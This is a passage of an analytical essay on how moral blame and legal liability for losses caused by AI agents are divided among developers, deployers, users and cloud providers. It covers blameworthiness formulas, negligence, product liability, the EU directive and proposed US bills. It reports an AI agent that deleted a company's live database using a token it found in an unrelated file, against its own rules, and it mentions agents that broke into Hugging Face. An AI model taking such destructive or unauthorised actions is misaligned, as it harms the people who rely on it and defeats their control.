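Dividing responsibility by knowledge fits the usual conditions for blame better. A developer that has seen its agent delete the wrong folder in tests seems more to blame than a shop that has never heard of the problem. But if responsibility depended only on what people knew, a developer could reduce its responsibility by testing less. Counting what each party should have known removes that incentive, but it revives the dispute about culpable ignorance. Even then, knowledge isn't enough to make someone responsible. A security researcher who has published a warning about the agent may understand its flaws better than anyone, but is not to blame for them.

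The researcher had no power to fix the agent, which suggests asking who could most easily have prevented the loss. This directs attention to the precautions that would have done the most good. However, the person who could most easily have prevented a harm is sometimes the victim. Customers could have kept their order confirmations with no effort, which would have let the shop rebuild its list, but it would be absurd to hold them mainly responsible. Being able to prevent a harm easily seems to count against people only if they had a duty to guard against it, which is also one of Kiener's conditions for strict answerability. A developer could abuse this ground, too, by selling a dangerous agent and telling users to check everything it does. These checks would add up to a great deal of work over a year, even if each took almost no effort.

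Benefiting from an agent is a better reason to ask someone to help pay for a loss it causes than to blame them for it. Many people feel that whoever profits from an activity should bear the harm it does, and a developer that earns money from every session can't very fairly leave strangers with the losses. But who benefits is a poor guide to who is at fault. The shop's customers benefit if the agent makes their orders cheaper, and a company may earn millions from an agent it tested thoroughly, while a volunteer who gives away a badly tested one earns nothing.

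The best grounds for blame are probably what each party should have known and what it could have done without undue effort or expense. These grounds work better together, since the security researcher knew of the risk but had no reasonable way to prevent it, and a shop owner who could easily have taken a precaution may have had no reason to think she needed it.

### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, combines these grounds in a formula. Call what a party did *a*, and something else it could have done *a′*. Let δ be how much lower the probability of the harm would have been with *a′*, or zero if it would have been no lower. Let c(*a*) and c(*a′*) be the costs of the two actions, and let N be a number greater than the cost of any action available. The party's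 degree of blameworthiness for the harm, relative to *a′*, is

δ × (N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) ÷ N

The "max" term is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if the alternative was no more expensive. The party's overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative, and is always between 0 and 1.

The discount for cost deals with cases like Bob's, where he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's sacrifice would have lowered the probability of Tom's death from 1 to 0, so δ is at its maximum. But if N is only slightly greater than the cost to Bob, his degree of blameworthiness is close to zero. A larger N gives cost less weight. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, so two people could agree on all the facts and still reach different figures.

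The definition normally uses the probabilities the party believed before it acted. That would be too generous to a driver who has had several beers and sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, or to a doctor who never read a drug's warning, so in such cases the definition allows the probabilities the person should have had. A developer that skipped its tests therefore can't rely on its own optimistic estimate of the risk.

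The formula leaves out the actual outcome. Two owners who took the same risk with the same alternatives get the same figure, whether the folder was empty or held 300 orders. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness in this sense "purely prospective". It fits Zimmerman's view of resultant luck and conflicts with Moore's. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't offer it as a complete account of moral responsibility, which they think also involves intention and whether the person actually caused the harm.

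The poisoner is also a problem for this definition. If he knows how strong the poisons are, and both victims would otherwise have lived, his degrees of blameworthiness before any discount are 0.65 and 0.95, although he meant to kill them both. The formula seems better suited to carelessness, where people object mainly to the size of the risk and how easily someone could have reduced it.

### Three precautions against one loss

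Suppose a shop's agent has a 2% chance of destroying important data in any year. The developer could cut this to 1% with more training. The deployer could cut it to 0.1% by withholding a credential (a password or key that lets software into another system). The user could cut it to 0.5% by keeping a separate backup. Nobody does any of these things. The last column of the table discounts for cost, assuming that training would cost 60% of N, withholding the credential 5%, and the backup 10%.

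| Party | Precaution | Chance of loss with that precaution alone | Reduction (percentage points) | Reduction after discount for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More training | 1% | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Deployer | Withhold the credential | 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.81 |
| User | Separate backup | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.35 |

The deployer's degree is about 0.018 on the formula's scale from 0 to 1. It is small because the loss was unlikely, so the figures are more useful for comparing the parties than for judging how bad any of them is.

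Before the discount, the reductions add up to 4.4 points, more than twice the risk that anyone could have removed. They add up to more because more than one party could have prevented the same loss. In 10,000 such shops there would be about 200 losses a year. More training would prevent 100 of them, withholding the credential 190, and backups 150, for a total of 440.

Blame therefore has no fixed total that the parties must share. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reject the assumption that it does, which the philosopher Alex Kaiserman named the "pie fallacy". They quote Zimmerman's remark on how easy it would be to escape responsibility if blame did have a fixed total: "Just invite a few more friends to participate." For example, if the three figures had to add up to 100%, the developer would get 23% of the blame. If a cloud provider could also have cut the risk by 1.8 points and failed to, that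 share would fall to 16%, though the developer had behaved exactly as before.

A party's figure does depend, however, on what it can reasonably expect of the others. Suppose more training would halve the risk whatever the others did. If the developer could count on every deployer to withhold the credential, training would cut the risk only from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the developer's figure would fall from 1 percentage point to 0.05. If it knew that half of its customers ignored its instructions about credentials, the figure would be about 0.5 points. A warning in the manual therefore excuses a developer only to the extent that the developer has reason to think people follow it.

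The degrees of blameworthiness can also add up to too little. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each expects the others to overfish whatever he does, so he thinks his own restraint would achieve almost nothing, and his degree of blameworthiness is very low. The same could happen in a shop where backups work only if the owner pays for storage and the employee checks the copies. If each justifiably expects the other not to do their part, neither could have reduced the risk alone, and the formula assigns zero blame to both.

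Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find such results disconcerting. They suggest also treating the group as a single agent, whose degree of blameworthiness in the fishermen's case would be close to 1. They leave open how to pass that blame on to the members. This is fairly easy in a shop, because the owner can assign both jobs and make sure people do them. It is harder when a developer and a deployer have never spoken.

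The result also depends on which harm we consider. If 1,000 shops use the agent, at least one will almost certainly lose data, with or without more training. The developer's degree of blameworthiness for "at least one loss" is therefore almost zero, even though more training would have spared about ten shops a year. It makes more sense to consider each shop's loss separately. The developer should then also spread the cost of training over all 1,000 shops, which makes the 60% in the table look much too favorable to the developer.

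### If the harm has to happen

Under Beckers's definition, a party is responsible for an outcome only if its action actually caused the outcome and it believed it could have made the outcome less likely by acting differently. If the action didn't cause the outcome, the party's degree of responsibility is zero, however reckless the action was.

In one of Beckers's cases, two assassins fire at the same victim. The faster bullet kills the victim, and the slower one misses because he has already collapsed. Beckers thinks the slower assassin is not responsible for the death, although firing was still blameworthy. On his account, a careless owner whose agent deletes an empty folder has zero responsibility for lost orders, while an equally careless owner who loses 300 orders has some. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives both owners the same figure.

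The accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Beckers defines responsibility for outcomes and leaves blame for later work. He holds that people can be to blame for an outcome only if they are responsible for it, so he would object to blaming the lucky owner for a loss that never occurred. But he could blame her as much as the unlucky owner for running the agent without precautions. That is close to Zimmerman's view that the owners deserve equal blame but are responsible for different things.

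Beckers's account is more convincing when a harm would have happened anyway. In a firing squad of ten where each member is sure that the other nine will shoot, none of them could have made the death less likely, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns each of them zero responsibility. Beckers finds this unacceptable. He also holds people responsible if they could have made it less likely that they themselves would cause the harm, without making the harm more likely. A developer might similarly argue that if it hadn't sold a risky agent, the shop would have bought an equally risky one from a rival. Beckers's condition rules out this excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also rules it out if the developer could have sold a safer agent, because it compares what the developer did with the best alternative and not just with staying out of the market.

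The need to establish causation is a disadvantage in practice. More training would have prevented about half of the losses in the 10,000 shops, but investigators often couldn't tell whether it would have prevented a particular loss. They could still estimate how much a precaution would have reduced the risk.

### The PocketOS deletion

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The cloud provider Railway hosted the database.

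Crane, the founder, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when a credential didn't work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

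The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its rules against destructive actions. Crane calls this a confession, but the record of commands is better evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what led to the action. The reply also doesn't show which people were at fault.

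A few days later, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. By then Railway had recovered all the data. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a deletion sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the same delay for deletions sent by software.

Crane says every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work, whereas Crane complained that a token for managing web addresses could delete a database at all.

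| Party | What it controlled | What could have prevented or limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which developed the model | How Claude was likely to act when a task went wrong | More training to stop and ask before deleting anything |
| Cursor, which built the agent around the model | Standing instructions and which commands ran without approval | A block on destructive commands until a person approved them |
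| PocketOS, deployer and user | The files the agent could read, where it stored the token, and its own backups | Keeping the token out of reach, or a recent backup with another provider |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What tokens could do, how fast deletions took effect, and where backups were | A delay on every deletion, and clearer choices of token |

The four grounds don't all point to the same party. All four companies sell something that depends on agents or the database, so benefit hardly distinguishes them. Causal contribution doesn't help much either, because the deletion required the agent's command, the exposed token and a system that executed the command immediately.

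If responsibility depends on what each party knew or could have known, all three may share it. Railway knew how its own deletions worked. It also warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted the backups, so PocketOS could have known that it needed a copy elsewhere. PocketOS had less reason to suspect the token, if Crane is right that nothing warned him. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor staff member publicly acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to stop agents from acting without approval. If so, Cursor had reason to doubt that its restrictions always worked, although the April incident may have involved a different failure.

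Comparing how easily each party could have prevented the harm gives a clearer answer. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and it extended the delay to deletions made by software within days of the accident, so the change can't have been very expensive. The delay would have made the deletion reversible whatever the agent did. A recent backup with another provider would also have spared PocketOS most of the damage at modest cost. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, Railway and PocketOS were therefore probably the most blameworthy for the lost weekend. Cursor could have required approval for such commands, but that would have interrupted programmers more often. Anthropic's position is the hardest to judge, because neither account covers how often Claude did this kind of thing or how much further training would have helped.

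Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He points out that he was using a leading model with explicit safety rules, as the vendors recommend, and that counts in his favour. But he also observes that such rules are only advice to a model. That is a good reason not to leave a powerful token where an agent can find it. Neither account is neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway's post promotes its other products for agents. Tom's Hardware still read the post as appearing to admit some culpability, and the post's admissions about the delay and the tokens are more credible because they count against Railway.

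The recovery is a good test of the two formal accounts. When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, nobody could tell him whether the data would come back. It came back because Railway kept copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure. The recovery was partly to Railway's credit, but it was good luck for PocketOS, which had not arranged it and didn't know it was possible. Under Beckers's definition, nobody is responsible for a permanent loss of data, because there wasn't one, though several parties may be responsible for the ruined weekend. The recovery doesn't change the risk of permanent loss that each party had taken beforehand, or its degree of blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

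### What a human supervisor can fairly bear

A person watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds at most to notice the deletion and stop it. Companies often respond to such accidents by promising that a human will supervise their agents. Whether it is fair to blame that person depends on what they can actually do.

Baum and colleagues divide failures between the supervisor and the company that provides the agent. The supervisor is at fault if she gives the agent careless or incomplete rules, or doesn't read the records of what it did. The provider is answerable if she sets sensible rules and the agent fails to follow them, or if the system can't represent them properly. When both fail, each is fully answerable. The deployer also has a duty to appoint a competent supervisor.

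Baum and colleagues also note that, of all the parts of supervision, people are worst at watching an automated system over long periods. Their attention drifts, and they get used to anomalies. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions a day and its supervisor has an hour to check them. If a proper check takes a minute, she can check only 60 actions, or 10%. If harmful actions are equally likely to turn up anywhere, even perfect checks would cut a 2% risk of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, so she deserves little blame if one gets past her.

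Now suppose that all the serious harm would come from deletions, that there are about 30 a day, and that the software holds each one until she approves it. She can check them all in half an hour and remove nearly all the risk. If she approves them without looking, she is seriously at fault. She may be equally diligent in both arrangements, but in the second she has a real opportunity to prevent the harm. Her employer and the developer decided which arrangement she got.

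It is fair to expect a supervisor to write clear instructions, examine the actions the system brings to her, and report problems, but much less fair to expect her to make up for a system that nobody could supervise properly. Baum and colleagues think companies should postpone using such systems, and they warn that written rules and regular reviews can create an illusion of control. Her employer's policies may also limit what she can tell the agent to do, in which case she isn't the only one setting its rules.

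Luck still affects whether her rules cover what the agent meets. But she has a weaker excuse for not foreseeing a gap in them if the same problem had appeared in the records for weeks and she had time to read them. If she had told her managers that she had six seconds for each action, and they changed nothing, they are more responsible than she is.

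## Who pays under current law when care was taken and harm still followed?

A supervisor who had six seconds to check each action may not be to blame for a deletion she missed, but someone still has to bear the loss. It stays with whoever suffered it unless another person has a legal duty to pay. The law has several rules for shifting losses, and they treat luck quite differently.

### Negligence

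A person is liable in negligence if they owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a kind they could have foreseen. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* describes a test of reasonable care from the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In symbols, this is B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss.

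Suppose a separate backup costs a shop £120 a year and cuts the yearly chance of losing £30,000 from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected loss of £450 a year (1.5% × £30,000), which is more than it costs, so an owner who goes without the backup is negligent. The calculation uses only what she could have known beforehand, so the owner whose agent deleted an empty folder was as negligent as the one whose agent deleted 300 orders.

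But a negligence claim also requires actual damage. Nobody can sue the first owner, because nobody lost anything, while the second may owe thousands of pounds. If the backup had cost £600 a year, neither owner would have been negligent for doing without it, and the loss would have stayed with whoever suffered it, except that customers could still demand refunds under their contracts with the shop.

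The damage also has to come from the risk that made the conduct careless. If a hospital's birthday-card agent overheated and started a fire, the hospital would not be liable for the fire just because it had been careless about patients' privacy.

In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, the legal philosopher Waldron (1995) asks whether negligence law is fair. In his example, a sign advertising a shoe sale distracts two drivers, Fate and Fortune. Fortune drives on safely. Fate doesn't notice that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist called Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life. The drivers were equally careless, but Fate may be ruined and Fortune pays nothing.

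Defenders of negligence law can reply that damages are not a punishment. Hurt has a claim against Fate but not Fortune, because only Fate injured him. Zimmerman could accept this and still hold that the drivers are equally to blame, since damages would depend on what each driver is responsible for. The reply explains why Hurt should not have to bear the loss himself. It explains less well why Fate should bear all of it, when many other drivers took the same risk and could share the cost.

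Insurance already spreads much of the cost. In Waldron's example, Fate and Fortune both pay premiums, and Fate's insurer pays Hurt. Waldron challenges the assumption that the liability behind the insurance is just in itself. Two insured shop owners might also pay similar amounts, but an uninsured owner who loses 300 orders is in Fate's position. Proposals to charge people for the risks they take, whether or not harm follows, would treat the owners alike.

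### Liability without fault

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. In the United States it applies to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, wants states to apply it to the most powerful AI models. It argues that developing them is highly risky even with safeguards, and that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence in their labs. Courts are unlikely to extend the existing rule to an ordinary file agent, because tidying a shop's folders is much less dangerous than storing explosives.

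A better reason for making a developer pay even when it took proper care is that it can spread the cost. If its agent causes 100 losses of £30,000 over 100 million sessions, it could cover them all by adding 3p to the price of each session. A shop that loses £30,000 once can't spread its loss this way. The argument is weaker if the harms all depend on one unlucky training run, because 10,000 losses would cost £300 million and might bankrupt the developer before it had paid most of its victims.

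Product liability makes the manufacturer pay if a defect in its product caused the harm. The standard example is a glass bottle that explodes because of a flaw that even a well-run factory occasionally produces. A chance failure by an AI agent resembles this in that one customer gets a bad result while thousands get good ones. It is more like a side effect of a medicine in that the product is the same for everyone. The bad bottle differs physically from the others, but every shop uses a model with the same weights, and the wrong deletion was an unlucky draw from a program running as usual. If courts compare the failure to the bottle, the developer pays every time. If they compare it to the side effect, the developer pays only if the risk was higher than people are entitled to expect.

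Under vicarious liability, employers have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. It seems natural to extend this rule to a shop whose agent does an assistant's job, but LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a legal wrong such as negligence. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach. LawAI would rather give agents duties of their own than ask courts to pretend that a human had acted. Under either approach, the shop would pay only if the agent's conduct fell short of what the law requires. If somebody had saved the orders in a folder called "old photos", a careful human assistant might have deleted it too, so the shop might not have to pay.

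Dogs have no legal duties either, and their owners can still be liable for what they do. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They call a low-risk system with a clear owner a "Pomeranian", and its owner would have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. Their example is New York City's chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips. A shop's file agent would presumably be a Pomeranian too, so the shop would be liable to its customers however careful it had been.

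The table applies these rules to the careful shop whose backup drive was ruined by a burst pipe on the night of the deletion.

| Rule | What the victim has to show | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care | Nobody |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | A dangerous activity caused the loss | Nobody, unless courts count running a file agent as dangerous |
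| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the loss | The developer, if the failure counts as a defect and the law covers this kind of loss |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a legal wrong at work | Nobody, unless the law treats the agent as an employee who did wrong, in which case the shop |

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires member states to apply product liability to software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a 1985 directive. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the only change is a software update, so an agent launched in 2025 could come under the new rules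 after a large enough update.

The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A deployer is not liable under the directive just for using an agent. It can become liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the agent, or substantially modifies it and then supplies it to others or puts it into service.

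Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The careful shop therefore gets nothing for its lost orders, which are business data. Its customers can't use the directive to recover their payments either, because it excludes purely financial losses.

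If the same agent wiped a family's holiday photographs, the family could claim for any resulting financial loss, including the cost of recovering the files. If they could restore a copy for free, they would probably have no material loss to claim. The developer's liability for the same mistake therefore depends on whose folder the agent deleted and whether another copy existed.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, however careful the manufacturer was. Courts must consider how people could be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. They must also consider how it might interact with other products and the effect of any ability to keep learning. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer can't avoid liability simply by telling customers that its agent sometimes deletes the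 wrong folder.

The directive's introductory notes say that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm it causes. This supports comparing an agent's chance failure to the exploding bottle. But the notes only guide how courts read the rules, and a developer could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that never makes mistakes. The notes also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to copies of a model, one successful claim could help thousands of other victims.

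Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be very hard if the agent names the right folder in 97 of 100 attempts to reproduce the accident. The directive helps them with several presumptions:

- Courts must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.
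- They must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

A claimant can show that proof is difficult without explaining how an AI system works. The developer can try to rebut each presumption, and good logs would help. Missing logs could count against it, because breaking certain safety rules can trigger a presumption, and those rules include legal requirements to keep logs.

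A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. This exception is important for AI agents because developers often host them and can change them at any time. If a customer carelessly fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

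The developer also has a defence if it can prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Birch, the developer whose tests caught 80% of harmful models, could defend itself in a negligence case by showing that a better test would have cost too much. Under the directive, that cost would be no defence if the better test could have revealed the defect, so Birch could owe compensation without having been at fault.

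Chance alone is a poor basis for this defence, because the directive's only test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and repeated trials can show that an agent sometimes names the wrong folder. The defence is more promising for a kind of failure that no researcher yet knows how to look for. Even then, discoveries made after release may count against a developer that still hosts its agent, because the relevant period includes the time when the product is under the manufacturer's control. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular types of product, so a family's chance of compensation may depend on where they live.

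In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. A business that loses data, or anyone suing a careless deployer, still has to rely mostly on national law.

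### The German ruling on Google's summaries

Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

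This reasoning makes it hard to plead bad luck. If a summary is Google's own statement, it hardly matters that the same model might have produced a correct one a minute later. But Google both develops and deploys the system, so the ruling offers little guidance on how to divide liability when the developer and deployer are different companies.

Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as acting for whoever deploys them. He cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. According to Schneier, the case may establish that companies have a duty of care over their chatbots' performance. Under that standard, unlike strict liability, a company that had taken proper care could still have a defence.

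Schneier also calculates that if a tenth of Google's summaries are wrong, Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The calculation counts one summary for every search, so the true figure is probably lower. But even at a hundredth of that rate, some harm would be almost certain.

### The United States in late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on liability for harm by AI agents, and courts were applying older rules, an approach the White House prefers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the president's chief adviser on AI, think existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate".

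Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar position. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes a speech on 25 September in which Ferguson said it was not yet time for new laws. He accused companies of trying to avoid liability by describing AI agents as if they were people. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

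Ferguson is right that a company shouldn't be able to blame its software. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), California law has since January stopped anyone who built, altered or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by blaming the system itself. But the comparison with a tool works best when the agent follows instructions, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Ruling out the agent as a defendant also doesn't show whether the developer, the deployer or nobody should pay.

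Lawsuits work only if existing law makes someone liable, and several lawyers doubt that it always does. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when no person chose the attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Negligence requires foreseeability instead of intent. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, says legal experts expect foreseeability to be a main issue in cases about AI accidents, and that fault may be hard to prove if even the developer did not expect what the agent did. By then, a non-profit group had already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and California, after issuing a subpoena in October, sued in November. These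 cases may show how strict the courts will be.

American product liability law could avoid some of these problems, but the Future of Life Institute notes that courts are unsure whether AI models are products. Some judges seem willing to treat them as products. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case against the chatbot company Character.AI in which the court allowed a product liability claim to go ahead, without deciding who would win.

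A bipartisan bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let a court infer a design defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and this one wasn't caused solely by something else. That could help the victim of a chance failure who can't show what went wrong inside the model.

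A second bill, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, would extend the hacking law to agents. The table shows the bill's conditions as given in a Taiwanese report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would create a duty of care for both developers and deployers.

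| Proposal | When a company could be liable | Would reasonable care protect a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A developer's system has a defective design or inadequate warnings, or a deployer substantially modifies or deliberately misuses it | Often, if no reasonable alternative design was safer |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | A developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards; or an operator knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage | Yes |
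| CLAIM Act | A developer's agent causes harm | No |
| Trump America AI Act | A developer or deployer fails in its duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Probably |

Of these, only the CLAIM Act would clearly make a developer liable for harm that occurred despite proper care. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing further bills on AI liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

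### When several companies are liable

Suppose a court finds the model's developer, the firm that built the agent around the model, and the deployer all liable for a customer's £90,000 loss. If they are jointly and severally liable, the customer can collect the full £90,000 from any one of them, but only once. A company that has paid more than its share can claim contributions from the others. This resembles Kiener's view that each contributor owes the victim a full answer, except that the companies eventually divide the cost.

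If the court sets the developer's share at 50%, the agent builder's at 30% and the deployer's at 20%, a deployer that pays the full £90,000 can recover £45,000 from the developer and £27,000 from the builder, and bears £18,000 itself. But if the developer is bankrupt, the deployer recovers only the £27,000 and bears £63,000, unless the law makes the builder cover part of the developer's share. Without joint liability, the customer would not have recovered the developer's £45,000. Joint liability therefore moves the risk of a defendant's bankruptcy from the victim to the other defendants, and how much each of them finally pays can depend on whether the others are solvent.

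When the EU directive makes more than one company liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and national law largely determines how they split the compensation. The victim's own fault can reduce what the companies owe, but a third party's conduct, such as a hacker exploiting a weakness in a defective agent, doesn't. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute proposes joint and several liability for companies along the supply chain of a powerful AI model.

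The AI LEAD Act would give deployers more protection. A deployer that had neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused the agent could be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach. Otherwise, even a careful deployer would be liable in the developer's place, though it could then try to recover the money from the developer.

### Contracts that move the loss

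Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss. A developer's contract might cap its liability at the fees a shop has paid over the past year, or require the shop to cover any claims by its customers. The Future of Life Institute says developers routinely use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or repair the model. Suppose the careful shop pays £240 a year for its agent and loses £30,000 of orders. With a cap at one year's fees, it could recover at most £240 from the developer, and would have to bear the other £29,760 itself or claim it from an insurer.

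There are good reasons to leave part of the loss with the shop. It knows what its folders are worth and the developer doesn't, and it might take less care over backups if it expected full compensation for every deletion. But these reasons don't justify such a low cap when the shop has already taken every reasonable precaution, because the shop can't make the model safer.

These contracts have less effect on people who never signed them. PYMNTS reports a law firm's warning that agreements between developers and deployers don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the agent in practice. The EU directive forbids any contract term that limits a company's liability to the injured person, but it still lets businesses divide some of the cost between themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to claim the money back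 from a small firm whose software it uses.

The directive's ban on such terms doesn't help the careful shop, because the directive doesn't cover lost business data. The AI LEAD Act would do more for a shop in the United States, since it would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable between a developer and a deployer. The shop would still have to show that the agent was defective, or that the developer was liable on some other ground, to recover more than the contract allowed.

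## Should penalties follow the risk taken or the harm done?

Companies usually pay for a loss only after something has gone wrong, however they divide it by contract. A regulator could instead charge every company for the risk it takes. Suppose each of 1,000 deployers runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. Charging each deployer $10,000 a year raises $10 million annually. Charging the full $10 million to whoever causes a loss raises the same sum on average, but about 37% of years will bring no losses and about 26% will bring two or more.

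Both rules give a rich deployer the same reason to be careful. A precaution that costs $5,000 a year and removes the risk saves the deployer $10,000 a year, either in charges or in expected damages. But a deployer with only $2 million is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages. Its expected payment under the second rule is $2,000 a year (0.001 × $2 million), so it has no financial reason to buy the precaution. If its agent does cause a loss, the victims will be $8 million short.

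The advantage of charging for harm is that nobody has to measure the risk. A regulator that charges for risk has to know that the risk is one in a thousand and notice when a deployer has removed it. If it charges every deployer $10,000 regardless, taking the precaution doesn't reduce anyone's penalty.

### Lewis's penalty lottery

Penalizing only harm also lets most deployers take the same risk as the unlucky one without penalty. The philosopher David Lewis examined a similar inequality in criminal law in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and is put to death, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence.

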